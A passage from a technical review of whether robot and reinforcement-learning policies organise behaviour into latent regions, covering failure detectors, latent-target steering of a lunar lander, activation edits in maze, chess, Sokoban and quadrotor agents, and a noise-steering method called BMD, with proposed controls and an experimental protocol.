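The features contain information about failure that carries over to new tasks. But the detector based on clusters did much worse than the others, and worse than one that looked only at actions. So although failures appeared as a single zone in the plot, the clusters did not predict failure well. K-means may have grouped the features by task instead, in which case failure could still have its own region that the algorithm missed.

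Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, need no recordings of failures. They calculate the average μ and covariance Σ of the last-layer features in the training data, then measure how far a new feature vector f is from them:

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance divides by the covariance, so stretching the latent space barely changes it. A detector that uses this distance treats all normal behaviour as one region and raises an alarm for anything outside that region.

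They tested the detector on six tasks with real robots, using about 80 attempts for each policy and task. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a detector finds more failures with fewer false alarms, ranged from 0.58 for one policy on a task with cups to 1.00 for another on a kitchen task. Chance on this measure equals the share of attempts that fail, so scores for different tasks are hard to compare. Within a task, a simple check of whether the robot's successive action plans agreed sometimes did better than the detector. The check scored 0.95 against 0.73 for the features with one policy on a precise block task, but 0.83 against 0.90 with another policy opening a drawer.

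*ActProbe* (2026) goes further and predicts failure from actions alone. Any claim that latent regions warn of failure should therefore include an action-only baseline.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a policy's activations into features, and gave features names such as "bowl grasped". They accepted a name only if it was correct nearly every time the feature was active, including in held-out episodes, and if no single episode supplied too many of the cases. No names for individual neurons or random directions passed this test. On one model, the named features detected failures with an area under the ROC curve of 0.991, the highest in these studies. The full activations scored 0.988 and gave twice as many false alarms.

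These features are directions rather than regions, but the naming rule would work for regions too. The detection score should also be compared with that of a detector that uses only elapsed time, which might already do quite well because failing steps tend to come late. In the recordings, an attempt ends when the robot succeeds or reaches a step limit, and a failure is counted as starting once the robot drops the object or falls behind the usual schedule.

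*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest thing to a "success region" in a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy generates actions by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an output. Successful attempts occupied a compact region, while failed attempts and those of the original policy were more spread out.

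The latent space in this study, however, contains action chunks. A trained network outputs each chunk, and a second, frozen network combines it with the state to produce a short sequence of motor commands. A chunk is therefore closer to a coded plan than to a latent point in the sense used so far, and a compact region means the robot made similar plans when it succeeded.

The comparison also mixes success with training time, because the failures came from partly trained policies and the successes from policies that had trained for longer. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy more consistent as it improves, so later attempts would cluster more tightly whether or not they succeeded. Comparing successes and failures from the same version of the policy would separate the two effects. Lyu and colleagues also did not test whether the region predicts success in new attempts. One of their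 statistics is puzzling because it places successful attempts further from the centre of the successful group than failed ones.

Failure prediction is also limited as evidence for modes. A lander that is low, tilted and falling fast will crash under almost any policy, so its latent points will predict the crash simply because they encode the state. The activations add evidence only if a predictor using them detects failures more accurately or earlier than an equally simple predictor using the state.

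### A protocol for one policy

A researcher could apply these tests to a single lunar-lander policy as follows:

1. Define at least two behaviours that use the same action, such as braking and hovering, from states and actions alone. Write down the definitions before looking at any activations.
2. Record 1,000 episodes from varied starting states. Use 600 to find clusters and 200 to choose settings, and leave the last 200 untouched until the end.
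3. Whiten the latent points and cluster them in all 64 dimensions. Use embeddings only for looking. Compare the silhouette score with that of a cloud without clusters.
4. Assign each step of the last 200 episodes to the nearest cluster. Calculate the mutual information with the action and with the behaviour labels, and the share of nearest neighbours from other episodes that show the same behaviour.
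5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with plain states and with 20 untrained networks, using the same number of clusters. Shift the actions and labels in time to find the chance level.
6. Repeat the clustering with new seeds, with resampled episodes and with five retrained policies, and measure how well the groupings agree.
7. Use the clusters to predict crashes 50 steps ahead, and compare the result with predictions from the state, the recent actions and the elapsed time.

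The results of step 5 should include a margin of error, calculated by resampling whole episodes. If plain states do as well as latent points in that step, the researcher can stop, because the clusters describe the lander's situation and there is no evidence that the policy organises it into modes.

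## Moving a policy from one region to another

To test whether a region causes the behaviour associated with it, an experimenter has to move the policy into the region and watch what it does next. Remman and colleagues did this by flying the lander until its latent point was close to the target. Other researchers have left the agent where it was and changed its activations, which separates the network's effects from those of the physics.

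### Steering the lander towards a latent point

Remman and colleagues needed policies that usually landed but sometimes failed. They trained policies with SAC, ran them for 1,000 episodes and chose two whose average return was high but whose worst return was low. Policy A had two hidden layers of 64 Mish units and averaged 135 points. Policy B had two hidden layers of 128 leaky ReLUs and averaged 206. An episode counts as solved at 200 points, and a crash deducts 100. They avoided ordinary ReLUs because their optimiser had to follow slopes, and the slope of a ReLU is zero for negative inputs.

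They also simplified the simulator. The standard version gives the craft a random push at the start, adds noise to the main engine, and doesn't let the side thrusters fire below half power. They removed all three features, so the same actions from the same state always had the same result. They also added a way to start the craft in any state.

For each policy, they found a failed episode and a successful one that began close together in latent space, according to a PaCMAP embedding. They took a starting state from the failed episode and a target latent point, z*, from the successful one. An optimiser then planned a sequence of actions to minimise:

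‖z* − f(s_T)‖, subject to sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ) and the limits on states and actions

Here f is the policy's hidden layers, s_T is the state at the end of the plan, and F is a simplified model of the craft's flight that leaves out contact with the ground. The objective depends only on the final latent point, so it doesn't constrain the craft's route or reward a safe landing.

The original formulation measured the distance to a whole region, but Remman and colleagues found the region hard to define, so they aimed at a single point they believed was inside it. This made the problem solvable, but the results can't show whether any other point in the supposed region would have worked, or whether a point just outside it would have failed.

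The solver found no solution when it used exact second derivatives. With approximate ones, it reached local minima, which are plans that no small change would improve, though a very different plan might be better.

### The four switches

Under Policy A, the craft in the failed episode fell straight down and hit the ground without firing its main engine. In the successful episode, the craft was more upright, and its latent point jumped to another part of the embedding when the main engine came on. Remman and colleagues chose a point in that part of the embedding as the target for the failing craft. In the resulting plan, the craft fired its main engine, which slowed the fall, and ran its side thrusters at full power, which the researchers expected to reduce the tilt.

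Under Policy B, the failing craft hovered and never landed. The plan moved the craft's latent point towards one from an episode that ended in a landing. Both experiments were then reversed, starting in the successful episodes and aiming at latent points from the failed ones.

| Policy | Behaviour at the start | Behaviour at the target | Original return | Return after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
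| A | Falling without braking | Braking and landing | −115 | +241 |
| B | Hovering without landing | Landing | −58 | +228 |
| A | Braking and landing | Falling without braking | +245 | −116 |
| B | Landing | Hovering without landing | +233 | −79 |

All four outcomes moved substantially toward the target. In the first rescue, however, the optimiser did some of the braking itself. The return covers the whole episode, including the planned part, so it doesn't isolate what the policy did after the plan ended.

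### The craft's state as a rival explanation

A feed-forward policy computes its latent point from the current state, so the optimiser could move that point only by changing the craft's state. The rescued craft was therefore in a different state from the failing one, and a slower, more upright craft is easier to land whatever the policy's latent space looks like.

We can make this objection more precise for Policy B, whose hidden layers are wider than its input. A leaky ReLU never gives two different inputs the same output, so different states have different latent points unless the policy's weight matrices are degenerate. To hit the target exactly, the optimiser would have to put the craft in the same state it was in during the successful episode. A deterministic policy would then repeat the successful landing, apart from small differences such as the shape of the ground, so we wouldn't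 need regions to explain the rescue.

In practice the optimiser only came close to its targets. If s* is the state that produced the target and J is the table of slopes of each latent coordinate with respect to each state variable, then near the target:

‖z − z*‖² ≈ (s − s*)ᵀ JᵀJ (s − s*)

The latent objective therefore measures a distance between states, and the network determines how much each state variable counts. If changing the tilt by 0.1 moves the latent point by 2 units, while changing the horizontal position by 0.1 moves it by only 0.2, then an error in tilt adds 100 times as much to the objective as an equal error in position. The optimiser will then straighten the craft even if it ends up a little to one side.

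This weighting could make a latent target work better than a physical one if training has made the network most sensitive to the variables that decide whether the craft lands. To check, an experimenter could run the same optimiser from the same starting states but minimise the distance to s* itself, with each state variable divided by its usual spread. If the craft lands just as often, using a latent target doesn't improve the landing rate.

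Another control would use target latent points outside the supposed landing region whose states are as slow and upright as the original target's. The match can't be perfect, since identical states have identical latent points, but the states can differ in height and horizontal position. If plans to reach these targets also rescue the craft, slowing down and straightening up are enough.

An easier check is to switch to a different policy, Policy B, when Policy A's plan ends. Policy B has its own latent space, so a region of Policy A's latent space can't explain why Policy B lands. If both policies land equally often from the states that Policy A's plans reach, the physical state is a better explanation than the region.

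These comparisons all need many episodes that nobody has selected by hand. The paper reports four successful switches but doesn't give the number of attempts. Even if the four were independent and unselected, the true success rate could be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. A fair test would draw a few hundred failed episodes at random, choose each target by a fixed rule, and count every solver failure as a failure of the method.

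The policies' average scores imply that about 31% of Policy A's episodes and 9% of Policy B's failed, assuming every episode scored like either the failed or the successful one in the table. Since most episodes appear to have succeeded, moving a failing craft to almost any ordinary state might be enough to save it.

The reverse switches rule out the idea that the optimiser is simply a better pilot, because the same procedure made things worse when the target came from a failed episode. Policy A's reversal adds little more, since causing a crash is easy. Policy B's is more informative because the craft went back to a specific and uncommon failure, hovering in place. Since the optimiser only approximately reached its target, a neighbourhood of states must lead into the hovering loop. But that neighbourhood could just as well be a region of heights, speeds and tilts. The reverse switches don't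 separate the latent explanation from the physical one, because switching in either direction changes the craft's state.

### Editing activations while the state stays fixed

An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the activations instead of the craft. But editing the last hidden layer changes the action by construction. The action head is linear, so adding a fixed vector to every latent point is equivalent to changing the head's bias, and the experimenter would learn nothing about regions. The effect also ends when the edit does, and overwriting z with the same latent point at every step would only make the policy repeat one choice regardless of the state.

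Edits to earlier layers can be more informative because the rest of the network still has to process them. An early example is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studies a policy with 15 convolutional layers that steers a mouse through mazes containing cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. An observer can tell these two behaviours apart without looking at activations, so they are good candidates for modes.

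A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Eleven of them appeared to track the cheese. Mini and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. The policy's preferred action at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure is a control that measures how much disruption comes from the swap itself.

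Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often made the policy walk to the matching place in the maze. The policy was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's position.

Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting it made the policy less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar "top-right vector" worked when added but not when subtracted. The two behaviours therefore did not act like opposite ends of one axis. Subtracting the cheese vector also often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit may have changed what the network detected in the maze rather than its choice between two strategies.

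### One vector for a behaviour

Poupart and colleagues used a fixed vector to make a grid-crossing policy favour the upper route. A random vector, included as a control, left the share of upper-route trips almost unchanged, at 45%. A vector fitted to the opposite goal raised the share of lower-route trips from 57% to 83%. They edited both hidden layers together, so the results don't show how much the edit to the first layer contributed. That edit is the more interesting one, because the edit to the second layer only shifts the action head's constants.

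Their chess experiment is a better test of whether behaviours are separate inside a network. They took a policy trained to predict the moves of club-level players and fitted one vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per vector. On new puzzles of the same tactic, a vector raised the average log-probability of the correct move by 0.40, which multiplies a typical probability by about 1.5. With all three vectors active, the gain was 0.80, a factor of about 2.2.

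The gain for each tactic was at least 50% larger when the vectors for other tactics were active too. This fits better with a shared direction that makes tactical moves in general more likely than with a fork mode and a pin mode in separate regions. If the modes were separate, pushing the network towards pins should do little for forks, and might make them worse.

In simulated football, the effect of steering depended heavily on the team. A vector for passing raised one team's completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match, while a random vector of the same size left them at 5.6. Another team, also steered towards passing but with a vector fitted to its own matches, dropped from 70 passes to 28. These averages come from five matches each and vary a lot, but they do not support the idea that a behaviour has one direction that works across policies.

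### A behaviour the policy never had

In the quadrotor study by Das and colleagues, a second network edited the policy's activations through features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers first ran the autoencoder without any edits, and the error in the robots' formation stayed almost the same, at 0.284. The edits therefore caused the later drop to 0.086.

A network trained to correct the policy's actions directly, with the same reward and amount of training, reduced the error only to 0.247. Editing activations may work better because the policy's remaining layers turn the edits into competent flight.

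In another task, the robots had to avoid surveillance cameras. The edits cut camera sightings per episode from about 3,600 to 1,150, and 96.5% of episodes had no collisions. The original policy had never encountered cameras. Only the second network received information about them, and it used the frozen policy to fly the robots.

The policy had no camera-avoiding mode before the experiment, yet edits to its activations produced the behaviour. A successful edit alone therefore does not show that the policy already had a region for that behaviour. To show that an existing region causes a behaviour, an experimenter needs to use activations that the policy produces on its own.

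Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examined the common method of adding an average difference between activations. In two models, the vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change they were meant to imitate. Vectors of natural length had little effect, as did replacing the activation at one layer with a natural one.

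The same could easily happen in a policy. The lander's possible latent points lie on a thin surface in a much larger space, and pushing a point far in a fixed direction will probably move it off that surface. Experimenters should therefore report how far each edited activation is from the nearest recorded one, and repeat the edit with activations copied whole from a real episode.

### Editing a policy's memory

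Editing a recurrent policy's memory can affect later steps without forcing the next action. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with three recurrent layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the agent's plans from these numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or that the agent never would. Each possible answer has its own 32 weights, and adding them to a square's memory makes the probe more likely to give that answer.

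The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the probe weights for a step in the correct direction to the first square of the long one. The agent then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Similar edits to the planned path of a box succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. In the researchers' examples, the plan that the probes read from the agent's memory also changed to the longer route.

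Bush and colleagues compared these edits with random ones of similar size, which succeeded 28% to 34% of the time for the agent's route and 4% to 31% for the box. Success varied widely between sets of random weights, so in levels this simple, a large enough disturbance of the short route can sometimes divert the agent by itself. The 200 levels of each type were also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Even so, the trained weights did much better, and the edited squares were often several moves ahead of the agent, which is good evidence that the memory contains a plan that guides later actions.

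The effect is weaker in harder levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) applied a more precise edit to a similar agent on standard difficult puzzles. Edits to the direction in which a box should move worked 49% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted the edit as successful if any worked. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7% of the time.

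The imposed plans also didn't last. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually found a better one and followed it. They suggest this may be because they edited only the current square, which left traces of the old plan elsewhere. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network builds plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A network that keeps doing this could quickly repair a plan with one altered step. Memory allows a mode to persist, but this agent keeps revising its memory based on the board.

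The Sokoban results support a version of the switching claim, since changing the agent's memory changes its strategy. They give less support to the idea that each strategy has its own region. The agent's plan consists of separate entries for 64 squares, each with five possible values, so its memory does not divide into a few regions with one strategy each.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* reports an experiment closer to moving a policy into a region. Its agents normally took about 250 steps to settle into a stable behaviour, but only about 50 when they started with a memory state copied from an episode in which the agent had already settled. The result was the same when the experimenters kept only the directions of the memory state that a correlation analysis had picked out and randomised the rest. In a negative control, the agent behaved as if it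 had lost its memory.

This edit comes closer than the lander experiments to isolating the network's role, because it changes the agent's memory and not its surroundings. The network also produced the copied state naturally. However, that state may have contained facts about the task, such as where to go, as well as a way of behaving. Copying memory from an agent that had settled into a different behaviour in the same task would help separate these facts from the behaviour.

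### Choosing a behaviour through the noise

A generative policy offers another way to change behaviour without moving the robot, because its action depends on both the state and random noise. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* presents a method, BMD, that trains a second policy to choose that noise. The method is meant to help when a robot has learned several ways to do a task from human demonstrations, such as grasping a cup from either side, since further training by reinforcement learning often leaves it with only one.

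BMD starts each episode by drawing a code c at random from a small set. At every step, a steering policy looks at the state and the code and chooses the noise w. The original policy, which stays frozen, turns the state and the noise into an action. A third network, q, tries to identify the code from the state that follows. The steering policy's reward is:

r = log q(c | next state) − log p(c)

With four equally likely codes, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39, when q assigns probability 1 to the right code, and zero when q assigns equal probability to all four. The steering policy therefore learns to behave in a recognisably different way for each code. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between the codes and the states. Training then adds the task reward, and a weight λ sets how much the variety of behaviour counts.

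The first test used a simple navigation task and three policies trained on demonstrations with one, two and four goals. The estimated mutual information was 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06, compared with ideal values of 0, 0.69 and 1.39. The zero estimate is reassuring because it means the method did not detect extra modes in a policy that had only one.

The paper then applied BMD to three fine-tuning methods. The table shows the results for the method that uses the noise to steer the policy. The tasks include three for a robot arm, one in which a four-legged robot walks, and one in which an arm completes three kitchen chores in any order. A mode counts as solved if the robot succeeds in at least 80% of its attempts at it.

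| Task | Modes solved without BMD | Modes solved with BMD | Overall success without and with BMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2.0 of 2 | 2.0 of 2 | 98%, 100% |
| Lift | 0.7 of 2 | 1.7 of 2 | 78%, 88% |
| Avoid | 2.0 of 24 | 10.0 of 24 | 100%, 100% |
| Walking | 1.0 of 4 | 3.7 of 4 | 100%, 97% |
| Kitchen | 1.0 of 24 | 2.3 of 24 | 99%, 82% |

These figures are averages of three runs. BMD preserved more variety in four of the five tasks, but it didn't always preserve most of the original variety. Before fine-tuning, the policy for Avoid had solved 20 of the 24 modes. A method that adds small corrections to the actions also kept 3.7 modes in the walking task without BMD. In the navigation task, when the experimenters moved the goals slightly, adding BMD to noise steering reduced success from 100% to 33%.

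Changing the code changes what the robot does, so the codes cause the behaviours. But these modes differ from regions of activations. The same state can lead to different modes, whereas a feed-forward policy without noise maps each state to a single latent point. The code also stays fixed for the whole episode, so it acts as a memory that the frozen policy lacks. And because the steering policy chooses the noise separately in each state, a mode need not correspond to any fixed region even in the space of noise.

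BMD also trains its codes to be distinguishable, but according to the paper, different codes sometimes produce the same mode because the objective can respond to small variations in the states. The experiments do not examine the frozen policy's hidden layers. To connect BMD with the 2024 hypothesis, a researcher could give that policy the same states under different codes, record its activations, and check whether they separate by mode.
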